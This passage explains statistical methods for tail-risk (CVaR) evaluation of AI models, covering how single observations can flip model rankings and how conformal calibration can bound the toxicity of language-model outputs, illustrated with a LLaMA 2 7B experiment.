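A small error in CVaR matters most when it changes which model is chosen. Mulumudi and colleagues construct a case with two models whose losses have a finite mean but infinite variance. One model has strictly lower true CVaR, but changing a single observation can reverse the choice made from the sample. The probability that a sample is one observation away from such a reversal falls slowly as the sample grows. In one version, making the sample 100 times larger reduces their lower bound on that probability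 only about tenfold, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

With scores between 0 and M, one observation out of N can move CVaR by at most M/(αN). For M = 10, α = 5% and 1,000 photographs, the limit is 0.2 for each model, so one photograph can't erase a lead of more than 0.4.

SHARP's log-risk offers less protection because of its logarithm. A harm of 1 on a single dimension adds about 13.8 to L. If the judges raised one dimension from 0 to 1 on a prompt already in a model's tail, the model's CVaR would rise by about 0.3, more than the 0.28 gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only two models whose ranks swapped under CVaR.

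Mulumudi and colleagues propose a sturdier estimate for such data, which caps extreme losses, splits the sample into blocks and takes the median of the blocks' results. They acknowledge that their method for choosing a model with this estimate is impractical when the models have many parameters. For a laboratory that designs its own score, a bounded scale is a simpler remedy.

### Guarantees for language models

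*Conformal* methods use a separate calibration sample to give guarantees that don't depend on how a model works. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, apply this idea to toxic answers. Human ratings of toxicity are expensive, so a deployed system has to rely on an automatic toxicity score that may not agree with them. The method finds a cut-off for the automatic score that keeps the CVaR of the *human* ratings below a target:

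1. Generate several candidate answers to each calibration prompt, and have people rate all of them.
2. For each possible cut-off, discard the answers whose automatic score reaches it.
3. Give the prompt the worst human rating among the remaining answers, or 0 if none remain and the system declines to answer.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of these ratings across prompts.
5. Choose the highest cut-off for which this bound, there and at every lower cut-off, stays within the target.

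Raising the cut-off can only add answers, so the worst rating never falls and neither does the true CVaR. At some cut-off, therefore, the true CVaR reaches the target. The method can go past that cut-off only if the confidence bound there is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time with a 95% bound. The guarantee holds however bad the automatic score is, although a bad score makes the system discard more answers.

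The strength of the guarantee depends on the confidence bound. The main version assumes that the estimated CVaR is approximately normally distributed, so its guarantee is exact only in the limit of a large sample. Two more cautious versions hold for any sample size. The simpler one relies on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which says that with probability at least 1 − δ the observed share of ratings below every level is within

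√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

of the true share, where n is the number of prompts. At 95% confidence this margin is 4.3% for 1,000 prompts. The bound then has to assume that an unseen 4.3% of prompts get the worst possible rating, so it gives no information at all about CVaR at the 1% level. The other version, which uses the Berk–Jones statistic, is tighter in the tails.

Chen and colleagues tested all three versions on 10,000 prompts with LLaMA 2 7B, an older language model, using 6,000 of the prompts for calibration. A standard toxicity classifier replaced the human raters, and a deliberately biased copy of it provided the automatic score. All three kept CVaR within the target for tails of 50%, 25% and 10%. The approximate version needed the fewest attempts to find an acceptable answer, and its advantage grew as the tail shrank. With this many calibration prompts, the simplest bound can add almost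 0.18 to the estimated CVaR at the 10% level, which is large relative to targets of 0.15 to 0.35.

The method works for any weighted average of quantiles with non-negative weights, including a single quantile, so it relies on law invariance and monotonicity but not convexity. It also assumes that ratings have a known maximum and that future prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, so the guarantee no longer holds if users start asking different kinds of questions.
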